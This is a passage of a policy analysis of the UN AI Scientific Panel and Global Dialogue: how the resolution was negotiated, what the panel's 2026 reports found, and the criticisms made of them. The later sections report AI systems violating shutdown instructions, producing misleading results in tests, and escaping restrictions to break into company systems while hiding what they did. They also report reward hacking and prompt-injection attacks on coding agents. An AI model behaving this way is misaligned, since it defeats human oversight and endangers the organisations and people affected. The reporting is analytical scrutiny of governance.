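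The Baltic states, which aligned themselves with the European Union's statement, were most worried about manipulated information and election interference. In the Latvian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by Baltic States during 2nd consultation of the intergovernmental process* (2025), they also asked governments not to duplicate existing forums.

China negotiated as part of the developing countries' bloc, although it is home to some of the leading AI companies. This may help explain why the bloc asked for access to AI and a strong role for governments, but not for inspections of developers. Rahimi-Midani reports that, in its own statement at the adoption, China pointed to its separate proposal, made at a conference in July 2025, for a new international organisation on AI cooperation. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, China urged them to treat capacity-building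 as a "core issue", as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records.

The American position during the talks is harder to establish. The United States let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, and Rahimi-Midani describes its delegation as calling for the meaningful participation of women and girls. Six months later, an American delegate told the Assembly that the panel and the dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The delegate was objecting to both bodies as such, so the statement is not evidence of which clauses American negotiators had tried to change. It does show that the earlier consensus did little to commit states to supporting the result.

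### How the wording changed

The International Chamber of Commerce quotes parts of the zero draft in its comments to the negotiators (ICC, 2025). CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, summarises that draft in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) and the first revision in *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The table compares both drafts with the later UN General Assembly texts.

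| Subject | Zero draft and revision 1 (March and May) | Revision 2 (4 June) | Revisions 3 and 4 (24 June and 17 July) | Adopted text (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts"; no "capabilities" by May | "opportunities, risks, and impacts" | Same | Same |
| SDGs | One of the dialogue's tasks | A stated purpose of its discussions | Same | Same |
| Human rights | One of the dialogue's tasks | One of six subjects | One of seven subjects | One of seven subjects |
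| Data | Not a listed task | Not a listed subject | "open data" | "open data" |
| Governments' part in choosing the panel | In March, the Assembly elects 40 of 60 members; in May, states choose half of an appointment committee | "due consideration" for states' nominees | Same in revision 3, but not in revision 4 | "due consideration" restored |
| Staff and money | Support from named UN bodies | "existing resources" and voluntary contributions | Contributions also made public | Same |

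The most important changes came in the second revision, in June. Until then, helping AI contribute to the SDGs had been one of several tasks of the dialogue, alongside human rights. The co-facilitators made the SDGs and closing digital divides the purpose of the dialogue's discussions, and placed human rights and safe AI in the list of subjects under that purpose.

The Group of 77 still rejected that draft. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reports that the group wanted arrangements that prioritised helping developing countries write their own AI policies and laws. The second revision had only two words on this subject, "capacity gaps". Three weeks later, the third contained a full clause on access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills, along with a new paragraph on capacity-building across the UN. The timing suggests that the group agreed to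 the text in return for these additions. At the adoption, it confirmed that capacity-building had been its first priority.

### Who would control the panel

Governments also disagreed about how much influence they should have over the scientists. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI for the bloc before he joined an American think tank. He writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that developing countries wanted a greater part in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration. The "Global North", he writes, "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

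In March 2025, the Group of 77 proposed a plenary of government representatives and a bureau elected by states, with independent scientists in working groups below them. Its model was the IPCC, where governments help to set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries. "Tenuous" understates this first request, but Oweke may have had in mind the weaker version in the first revision, a "Plenary on AI" that would have met twice a year to comment on the panel's work.

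A serious argument for the bloc's approach is that governments find it harder to dismiss answers to questions they helped choose. Developing countries could also have made sure that the panel studied problems richer countries overlook. The disadvantage is that governments can delay or soften findings they dislike. Oweke himself notes that an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years and that political disputes have made approval harder. An AI report that took that long would describe systems no longer in use.

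The co-facilitators tried several compromises on appointments. In the zero draft, the Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts to run the panel and the Assembly would have elected another 40 to contribute. The first revision replaced this with a single panel of 40, appointed by a committee of 20. States would have chosen ten of the committee's members and the Secretary-General the other ten.

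Under the adopted text, the Secretary-General publishes criteria, invites candidates and recommends 40 of them for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General must also give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments. The co-facilitators left out this duty in July, but it was back in the text by August. Iran, a member of the bloc, wanted a stronger rule. Rahimi-Midani quotes its view that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States".

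Opponents of government influence got most of what they wanted on the content of the reports. The panel's co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views", which lets governments put pressure on the scientists. But the reports do not need government approval, so governments cannot formally veto any of the wording.

There was wider agreement on protecting the panel from technology companies. In early June, the co-facilitators only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but by the end of the month disclosure was compulsory. Declaring a conflict does not disqualify a candidate, and up to two employees of the same AI company can still serve.

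Governments could not agree on how the panel should work, so the resolution contains no procedure for reviewing drafts, settling disagreements or deciding which evidence to accept. Oweke calls it "vague" and blames "political expediency". This large gap gives the scientists freedom, but it also lets their critics attack the rules as well as the findings.

### How the military exclusion became wider

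The words on military AI became stricter with each revision in June and July.

- **Revision 2:** The co-facilitators mentioned the "non-military domain" only when they described the Compact.
- **Revision 3:** They wrote that the resolution "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes.
- **Revision 4:** They extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". This wording is also in the adopted text.

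The last step matters most because it extended the limit from the resolution to the scientists' own activities. This put a chapter on AI in nuclear command, for example, outside the remit. If the limit had covered only the resolution, the scientists would have had some room to argue that their studies could go further.

In June, Global Partners Digital objected that the military exclusion could leave out dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. Chatham House raised the same problem after the resolution was adopted. The adopted wording partly addresses this because it excludes AI "for military purposes" rather than every technology an army could use. Like the Compact, though, the resolution does not settle borderline cases, so a government could still object that a study exceeded the mandate.

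The Baltic states wanted AI governance to be based on international humanitarian law, the law that applies in war, as well as on human rights law. The adopted text refers to international law only in general terms.

### What the panel may write

The panel's main task is to combine and evaluate existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. Its members do not run experiments, and they have no right to see companies' unpublished test results.

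Proposals from earlier in 2025 would have given the panel a more active role. The co-facilitators' February outline, *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (United Nations, 2025), included "horizon scanning", early warnings about fast-moving technologies, and targeted research on gaps in capacity. The bloc wanted the panel to be able to commission studies, especially on the needs of developing countries. The adopted text includes none of these tasks. Negotiators had previously dropped an early-warning task that appeared in the first draft of the Compact.

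Reviewing existing research, as the IPCC does, is a sensible job for 40 volunteers, but it suits AI less well than climate change because so much of the evidence on AI belongs to companies. Oweke points out that industry pays for a large part of AI research, which favours commercial applications over the effects on society. A panel that summarises this literature accurately will reproduce its gaps. If nobody has published good research on how an AI system might escape human control, the panel can report that the research is missing but cannot do the research itself.

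The report must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". "Non-prescriptive" was new in June, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), and it matches the Nordic request for a panel that makes no policy recommendations. The scientists could report, for instance, that independent tests before release had found dangerous abilities that a developer had missed, and could probably add that compulsory tests would find more. They could not tell governments to make the tests compulsory, although a clear finding can leave a government with little doubt about what to do.

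The panel's remit lists opportunities, risks and impacts together without weighting them, so the members may divide their reports among the three as they like. The resolution uses the word "risks" once and never uses "catastrophic", "existential" or "loss of control". The panel may still study these subjects, since they are plainly risks. But a yearly report almost entirely about farming and education would also satisfy the resolution, as long as it contained something on risk.

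It is unclear how quickly the panel could warn governments about a new danger. The text provides for one annual report "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". On a strict reading, the briefs are part of that report. Oweke reads the clause more broadly and expects briefs to appear between annual reports, with less scientific review than the main findings receive. If he is right, the panel could publish an urgent warning within months.

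### Seven subjects with a development purpose

The dialogue is a platform for governments and others to discuss cooperation, share good practice and hold open discussions on AI governance. These discussions take place "with a view to" two aims: enabling AI to contribute to the SDGs, and closing digital divides between and within countries. Seven subjects follow:

- (a) the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
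- (b) capacity gaps, including access to AI applications and high-performance computing in developing countries;
- (c) what AI means for society, the economy, ethics, culture and language, and its technical implications;
- (d) compatibility between different approaches to governing AI;
- (e) respect for human rights, and their protection and promotion;
- (f) transparency, accountability and robust human oversight;
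- (g) open-source software, open data and open AI models.

Safety is the first of the seven subjects listed, but the order has no legal effect. All seven come under the development purpose, so safe AI is a means of achieving the SDGs and narrowing digital divides. Governments did not make development depend on safety or give safety a purpose of its own, such as preventing large-scale loss of life.

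A determined delegate could easily get around the purpose clause. A speech about preventing an engineered pandemic would fit it, for example, because such a pandemic would set back every one of the SDGs. The clause matters more when time is short and the dialogue's co-chairs have to choose its main topics. They can easily justify a session on AI in schools, but they would have to explain how a session on testing the most advanced models relates to the SDGs, which makes that session easier to leave out.

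The adopted resolution gives human rights less prominence than several governments had wanted. The Nordic countries had asked for human rights and the SDGs to be equally central to both bodies. In the resolution, the SDGs are part of the dialogue's purpose, and human rights are subject (e) for discussion. The description of the panel's task does not mention human rights. Global Partners Digital had also asked for formal links to the UN human rights office and to the review in which states examine each other's human rights records, but the resolution contains neither.

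Data received even less attention. It appears only as "open data" in subject (g), next to open-source software and open models. The resolution does not mention privacy, the origin of training data or the people whose records developers use. A delegate could raise these under human rights or accountability, but the only data that governments named is data anyone may use, which concerns access more than protection. The list also puts both openness and safety on the agenda without any guidance on how to choose between them when they conflict, for example when an open data set would help someone design a pathogen.

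The resolution gives much more space to capacity-building. Besides subject (b), it has its own paragraph, in which the Assembly "stresses" that the work of both bodies will help to inform and improve such efforts. UN agencies are to consider that work when they give countries "tailored assistance". This is the resolution's clearest route from the panel's findings to practical action. For example, if the panel reported that few governments could test AI models for danger, an agency could respond with training. The resolution has no similar paragraph on what should happen to the panel's findings on safety.

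At the resolution's adoption, the speaker for the Group of 77 said that the benefits of AI were "contingent upon" fair and inclusive international governance. This condition concerned equal access and a voice for developing countries, and included no duty to test or control AI systems. Governments did not put it in the resolution.

### What remained of the Advisory Body's plan

Governments kept the two bodies that the Advisory Body had recommended but reduced their work.

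| Feature | Advisory Body's plan (2024) | Resolution 79/325 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 30 to 50 | 40 |
| Regular reports | One a year, plus a digest on the SDGs every quarter | One a year |
| New risks | Separate reports when needed | Thematic briefs, on subjects the panel chooses |
| Dialogue meetings | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Serious AI incidents | Governments share information voluntarily | No provision |

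The end of the SDG digests is surprising, since the bloc had twice asked for quarterly digests on themes chosen by the panel or by the bloc itself. Ending them made the panel's remit more even, because the scientists now cover everything in one report and can decide what to emphasise.

The loss of incident sharing is more serious for safety. If an AI system caused a country's hospitals or power grid to fail, its government could still describe the event under "lessons learned", but no one would expect it to. The resolution does not define a serious incident or provide a form for reporting one. Countries that wanted to learn from each other's accidents would have to make their own arrangements.

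Meeting once a year also limits what the dialogue can do. It has at most two days for a ministerial segment, the presentation of the panel's report and discussions on seven subjects. The Advisory Body had envisaged two meetings a year, one of which could concentrate on risks. With a single meeting, time spent on safety reduces the time available for other subjects.

### Limits of money, power and time

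The panel and the dialogue cannot inspect laboratories, demand documents or make decisions that bind governments or companies. The resolution does not require developers to answer the panel's questions. Candidates for the panel must disclose their financial interests.

Money was another reason for caution. The co-facilitators' zero draft named the UN's new digital office, ITU and UNESCO as the bodies that would provide staff. By June, the text no longer named them, and the Secretary-General had to find support within existing resources. Oweke explains that governments did not want to give the job to the digital office alone. They had watched UN bodies compete for shrinking donations, lobby for larger mandates and offer self-interested advice about the rules. He says governments wanted the UN to give the panel only administrative and logistical help.

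The adopted text directs the Secretary-General to use the whole UN system, including its inter-agency working group on AI. This spreads both influence and responsibility, so if a report is late because nobody has edited it, no single office is clearly at fault.

Donors are supposed to fill the funding gaps, and the resolution invites companies as well as states to contribute. Chatham House reported that experts were concerned that money from technology firms could weaken the two bodies' independence. The bloc had asked in March for full transparency about funding, and the third revision required donors' contributions to be public. Disclosure helps outsiders notice conflicts of interest, but there is no limit on how much one company may give and no rule against gifts from companies whose products the panel is assessing.

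Reliance on voluntary funding also affects who can attend. The resolution encourages donors to pay for delegates from developing countries to travel, but does not require them to. In April 2026, three months before the first dialogue, the Group of 77 (2026) was still stressing the need for travel support. Some of the people disadvantaged by digital divides could therefore be absent from a forum meant to close them.

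The review clause softened during the talks. In early June, the co-facilitators wrote that the Assembly would review both bodies at its eighty-second session, when it reviews the Compact. The bloc had opposed any such review because it wanted the bodies to last. From the third revision on, the draft provided that their continuation "may be considered and decided upon" at that session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028.

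If governments decide nothing, both bodies will probably continue, since the first panel members' terms run until February 2029, after the session ends. But governments could use the review to widen the remit by adding the early warnings they removed in 2025, or to narrow it by cutting the study of risk.

### The "common understandings" due from the second dialogue

Negotiators disagreed until the last weeks about whether the dialogue should lead to an agreed text. The bloc wanted policy recommendations and shared frameworks, while the Nordic countries wanted no negotiated outcome. The co-facilitators changed the clause on this question in every version.

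| Version | What governments would produce |
|---|---|
| Revision 1 | A declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt |
| Revision 2 | A chapter on AI governance in the review of the Compact |
| Revision 3 | A separate Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Revision 4 | A negotiated declaration, which companies and others could also endorse |
| Adopted text | "common understandings on priority areas" |

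CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that the idea of a separate resolution was contentious. It ranks the last change as the most significant between July and August: negotiations became "consultations", and the declaration was dropped.

The two co-chairs of the second dialogue, due in New York in 2027, are to consult governments and try to agree on which areas of AI governance matter most internationally. One co-chair will come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. They are to draw on the summaries of previous dialogues and on contributions from companies, academics and civil society. The result will go to the review of the Compact as an "input", which governments at the review need not follow.

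"Common understandings" are weaker than a declaration, but unlike the summary that the co-chairs write after each dialogue, they need the agreement of governments. A government that dislikes the summary can say that it never agreed to it, but it would find a sentence in the common understandings harder to disown.

The clause also refers only to "priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance", without tying them to development. Governments could choose uncontrollable AI or the misuse of biological models as a priority without explaining how it serves the SDGs, provided they stayed out of military matters. This makes it the most useful clause in the resolution for anyone who wants the UN to treat catastrophic risk as a subject in its own right. But the resolution does not define what counts as agreement, and if the co-chairs follow the UN's usual practice of consensus,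 a few determined governments could keep the subject out.

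## How the Scientific Panel has read its remit in 2026

The General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's 40 members by recorded vote in February 2026. The United States opposed the appointments because it objected to the panel itself, but two Americans became members. China and Germany also have two members each, the most that Resolution 79/325 allows, and the other 34 members come from 34 different countries. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports that there were more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries.

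Like China, Secretary-General Guterres suggested what the panel's members should concentrate on. In New Delhi on 20 February, he said the panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality" (Arab News, *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI*, 2026), a task the resolution does not give it.

The members first met in March and began work under two elected co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who has warned for several years about catastrophic risk. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won a Nobel Peace Prize and has documented how online platforms spread disinformation.

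### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), on 1 July. The members wrote it in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and over 60 times online. They reviewed existing research, as their remit requires, and listed 386 references. The report represents a "broad consensus", so no member had to agree with every point.

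The members did not explain how they searched for studies or chose between conflicting ones, and they did not rate their confidence in each finding. They wrote only that they had concentrated on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks. Their findings cover seven domains.

| Domain | Main finding | Evidence that the panel cited |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and its direction | AI is moving from answering questions to acting by itself, and tests and rules are not keeping up | The length of some software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months |
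| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI built for one task brings real gains where staff and infrastructure are ready | A health assistant made for one country's system was 93% accurate in sorting patients, against 85% for a foreign one |
| The economy | Gains are not automatic, and it is unclear who will receive them | Forecasts range from under 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output |
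| Security, systems and environment | Risks are growing faster than the means of managing them | Hidden instructions tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Harm comes more from how companies design systems than from single outputs | Additional training made a model up to 51% more persuasive |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI serves few cultures well, and children face greater risks than adults | Developers optimise models for only a small fraction of over 7,000 languages |
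| Governance and reliability | Rules are fragmented, and few people measure whether they work | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist |

The evidence is most useful where the members explained why the same technology had different effects. In an experiment in Türkiye, nearly a thousand secondary school students practised mathematics. During practice, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than those without AI, and those with a tutoring system that gave only hints did 127 per cent better. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot fell behind. Those who had used the tutoring system largely avoided this because it had made them work through the steps.

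The evidence on jobs is less settled. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others. Danish researchers found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel took the difference as evidence that institutions affect the outcome. That is plausible, but the studies also cover different groups of workers.

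The panel described how developers had used Anthropic's Mythos model to find security flaws in common software. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The same ability helps attackers, and the panel did not predict whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

A language gap can become a safety problem, as one example from the domain on culture shows. Machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

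### The space given to catastrophic risk

The panel arranged its evidence in two main chapters. One has eight sections on themes that cut across subjects, and the other covers the seven domains in 18 pages. The table gives approximate figures for both, including boxes and charts.

| Subject | Chapter on cross-cutting themes | Chapter on the seven domains |
|---|---|---|
| Development and unequal access to AI | Three sections | 2 pages |
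| Rights, information, culture and children | Two sections | 5½ pages |
| The economy | Parts of several sections | 1½ pages |
| Cyberattacks | Part of one section | 1½ pages |
| Loss of control | Parts of two sections | Four short passages |
| Biological attacks with the help of AI | Nothing | One clause |

By this measure, catastrophic risk is a minor subject. Outside the references, the word "catastrophic" appears twice, and "existential" and "extinction" do not appear at all. The longest passage on biological misuse is in a list of gaps in the evidence, where the members wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but that scientists do not understand well how far this could lead to deliberate pandemics.

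The panel wrote that developers have no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and some can recognise a test and produce misleading results. The panel also raised concerns about using AI to build AI. Developers reportedly use it to write 75 per cent of their new code, and if this speeds up progress, the resulting systems may be harder to control.

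Press coverage gave readers a different impression. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) opens with Bengio's comment, from a statement issued with the report, that there is no guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The Scientific Panel's report makes a narrower claim, that there are no scientific guarantees that "AI agents will not violate instructions". In her statement, Ressa instead warned that humanity "will fail to realize the gains" AI promises if it stays on its present course, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

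### Whether the subjects depend on one another

Most of the report treats development, rights, security and the economy separately, but several passages connect them. Under human rights, the Scientific Panel wrote that failing to address AI's risks weakens society's ability to benefit from it. Elsewhere, the Panel called the benefits of general-purpose AI "conditional on policy and institutional choices".

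These claims describe cause and effect. They do not make one goal conditional on another, as a mandate can, because nobody is denied a benefit for ignoring a risk. But they give governments a reason to write such conditions, which the resolution did not do.

The best-supported connection between development and safety is language. AI models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so spending on those languages would serve both goals. Safeguards designed for one region may also miss scams common in another, such as mobile money fraud in East Africa.

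The panel also examined the conflict between openness and safety, which Resolution 79/325 had not resolved. When a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), people in any country can adapt the model, keep sensitive data at home and go on using it even if the company objects. But others can remove its safeguards, and the company cannot see or stop misuse. The members wrote that governments need to close this safety gap to benefit from open models as they become more dangerous. They did not say how dangerous a model would have to be before a company should stop publishing its weights.

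The panel presented capacity-building as a means to safety as well as to development. It suggested that national and regional AI safety institutes could help countries that now depend on systems they cannot inspect. The Global Dialogue's terms, by contrast, describe safe AI only as a means to development.

The panel did not extend this reasoning to loss of control. It did not examine, for instance, how an uncontrollable system would affect health services or human rights in countries that had no part in building it. A government interested mainly in development could conclude that the passages on control do not concern it.

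### How the members interpreted unclear parts of the remit

In 2025, negotiators removed the word "capabilities" from the panel's task. The members still described their mandate as covering AI's "state, risks and capabilities", and made the technology's progress their first domain. This is a sensible reading, since judging the risk of an AI system requires knowing what it can do.

The Scientific Panel also read the clause on thematic briefs broadly. It announced that it would publish these "in addition to" the annual report, as issues arose. Its examples of future subjects included the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not loss of control.

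The requirement to be "non-prescriptive" proved harder to follow. The members wrote that "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and that AI agents require action. They also called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for a permanent dialogue with developers and suggested that the Secretary-General's proposed fund might help. They did not tell governments which laws to pass, but the sentence on legal incentives comes close to a recommendation. A government that already thinks the UN is overreaching could also reasonably complain that a UN panel favours a UN platform.

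The members were more cautious about military AI. They left out autonomous weapons and any malicious use of chemical and biological technologies that concerns the military domain. This puts a state weapons programme outside their remit even if it uses an ordinary commercial model.

### The thematic brief on loss of control

The panel released its first brief on 21 September 2026, less than three months after the preliminary report. The brief concerned an incident between May and July in which AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped their restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

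The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew on both companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. It defined loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) presents its main conclusions.

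The most immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but the panel was more worried about training. It found that agents trained by current methods can develop their own goals, break safety rules on purpose and hide what they have done. A more capable agent might understand the safeguards and plan around them, so better security would not necessarily solve this, and stopping this incident did not show that people could stop the next one.

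*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, attributes some of this behaviour to two problems in training. In reward hacking, an agent scores well without doing what its developers wanted. In reward tampering, it interferes with the scoring itself. A more capable agent may be better at both, and at concealing them.

The panel declined to estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it refused to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will remain controllable. It reported that some experts find human extinction plausible, that others find it very unlikely, and that nobody has a reliable estimate. This is a fair account of the disagreement, but it gives a government little help in deciding how much to spend on prevention.

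The panel made no recommendations. It described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle danger through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. It also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. This observation is a strong argument for the shared reporting of serious incidents that the Advisory Body had proposed and governments had left out of the Global Dialogue.

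The press release's claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" goes further than the evidence. The incident shows that one leading company's safeguards failed, and the panel cited other cases of misaligned goals but did not survey how well safeguards work across the industry.

### Collective security and the non-military limit

The panel suggested that AI safety might no longer concern only the companies that build AI and could be becoming "a matter of collective security", because a local failure could spread to other organisations and countries. At the UN, collective security usually means that states act together against threats to peace, and the Security Council has primary responsibility for it. This raises the question of how the phrase fits the panel's remit, which excludes military AI.

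Resolution 79/325 excludes AI "for military purposes", so the exclusion depends on how the technology is used, not on how severe the consequences are. OpenAI's agents were civilian, and would still have been civilian if they had disabled a power grid in another country, so they fit within the Panel's remit. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, makes a similar distinction in its 2026 yearbook, which treats military uses of AI separately from the risks that civilian AI poses to international peace and security.

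The limit still prevents the panel from studying agents that an army trained by the same methods, even though they might behave in the same way. It also prevents the panel from properly assessing a military response to a runaway civilian system, such as a cyberattack to shut it down. The panel can therefore describe loss of control as a threat to collective security, but it cannot examine much of what states would do about it.

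The suggestion has political value because the Security Council, unlike the panel, can bind governments. Bengio addressed the Council two days after the release (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

### A comparison with the International AI Safety Report

Another group of scientists was already reviewing the evidence on AI risk before the UN panel existed. The British government led the effort to start that review, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). The latest edition of the group's report is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026).

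| | UN Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
| Authors | 40 members, appointed for three years | Over 100 contributing experts |
| Leadership | Bengio and Ressa | Bengio |
| Sponsors | The UN General Assembly | The nations at the Bletchley summit of 2023 |
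| Governments' role | They appoint the members but do not approve the findings | 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers |

Because their subject is narrower, Bengio and colleagues can concentrate on questions such as whether a model can deceive its testers, and need not cover crop forecasts or the labour market. The UN panel covers those subjects and has a mandate from the General Assembly, which includes the many countries that did not take part in the safety summits.

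The two are less independent than the table suggests. Bengio leads both, and Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist, is also involved in both. The UN panel cites the Safety Report for several of its central claims on risk, including that governments must either act on weak evidence or risk acting too late. Agreement between the two should therefore not count as independent confirmation.

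The preliminary report mostly brought existing findings on loss of control to a larger audience. The September brief added more because it examined a recent incident that the February Safety Report could not have covered.

### Criticisms of the panel's work

**Human responsibility.** The panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, objects to this definition in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026). He notes that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", while the panel's mentions neither people nor objectives. He thinks governments that adopt the panel's language will find it harder to see who is accountable. His best example is the panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", or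 excessive flattery, even though companies trained the chatbots and then decided to release them.

Salvaggio is right about that sentence but goes too far in describing the people responsible as "effectively absent". The panel wrote that private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025 and make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. It also described AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable". The law can hold a manufacturer responsible even if a definition does not mention one. Some behaviour, such as hiding a violation from a tester, can result from training without anyone intending it. A company may still be liable, but governments need to know that good intentions would not have prevented the behaviour.

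The panel gave a partial answer in its September brief, explaining that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices". Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reply that the panel did not keep to this, quoting a passage in which agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the benefit of a group.

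Tucker and colleagues also argue that the incident was mainly a failure of corporate oversight. They think existing grounds for corporate liability are enough to justify action, without a contested theory about catastrophe. This would help in court, where a victim would only have to show what a company had done.

But liability usually takes effect after the harm, and the panel noted that some losses could be too large for a single firm to cover. It also noted that it can be hard to prove causation or decide what counts as reasonable care. A court may be enough to deal with a stolen password or a broken server, but no company could pay the damages for an accident that kills millions, so governments would also need ways to prevent one.

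Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke criticises the resolution for not even establishing how the panel should adopt its rules. The comparable bodies on climate and biodiversity each have a plenary of governments that decides on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. He also points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

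Each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, and company scientists know things about advanced AI that few academics can find out. However, the promise does not remove a financial interest, and employees know without being told that a harsh finding could lower their employer's share price. Four members could not outvote the others, but because the panel works by consensus, they might be able to soften the wording of its findings.

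In a July paper, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden called for much more disclosure (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They objected that the panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and that it had not published its members' interests. They proposed a permanent committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when a member must withdraw. One of the five, Virginia Dignum, had belonged to the Advisory Body that recommended creating the panel.

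They also asked for the panel to be more firmly separated from the UN's digital office, which coordinates its secretariat. The Scientific Panel states that its editors answer to the members on content. But it lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, including three from UNESCO, and governments had wanted the UN's role to be administrative. The panel could answer most of these complaints by publishing its procedures and declarations of interest before its next annual report, due in May 2027.

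The Umeå researchers thought the preliminary report emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the harms of existing systems less thoroughly, but the report gives far more space to rights, information, culture and children than to loss of control. Their complaint about method is stronger, because the panel did not explain how it chose or ranked its subjects. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the interests of the panel's best-known members. The panel's choice of loss of control for its first brief raises the same question, although an incident at a leading company was a good reason to act quickly.

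There is also a case that the panel has written too little about catastrophe. If AI could help someone start a pandemic, one clause and an entry in a list of evidence gaps are a weak response, even from scientists unsure how large the danger is. The panel's remit allows it to point out missing research, so it could have set out which experiments would reduce that uncertainty and what information companies would have to release.

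## What governments asked for at the first Global Dialogue, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, days after the Scientific Panel published its preliminary report. Governments did not have to agree on any text, so their statements are good evidence of which goals they themselves connect.

### Two days of short speeches

Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200. The higher figure may count registrations, since the UN's technology envoy said at the opening that more than 4,000 people had registered.

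The first morning began with speeches by UN leaders and a presentation by the panel. Governments then spoke in plenary that morning and the next afternoon, with thematic discussions in between. Each country had three minutes, and heads of state and groups of countries had five, after which the microphones switched off automatically. On the second day, the co-chairs apologised to governments that had not been able to speak.

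These limits affected what delegates heard about safety. The speaker for the Group of 77 and China had her microphone cut off before she reached the paragraph on safe AI, accountability and human oversight in the bloc's written text. The European Union's written statement calls for information-sharing and "cross-border preparedness" in response to frontier AI (the most advanced systems), but the transcript of its speech does not include that sentence.

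### Four themes from seven subjects

The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, grouped the seven subjects in Resolution 79/325 into four themes:

- AI's opportunities and its social, economic, cultural, linguistic and technical implications;
- bridging AI divides, which combined capacity gaps with open-source software, open data and open models;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, combined with compatibility between countries' rules;
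- human rights.

Transparency, accountability and human oversight had no theme of their own, but speakers raised them under both safety and human rights. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* shows that the first theme originally included "ethical" implications, but the word is missing from the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

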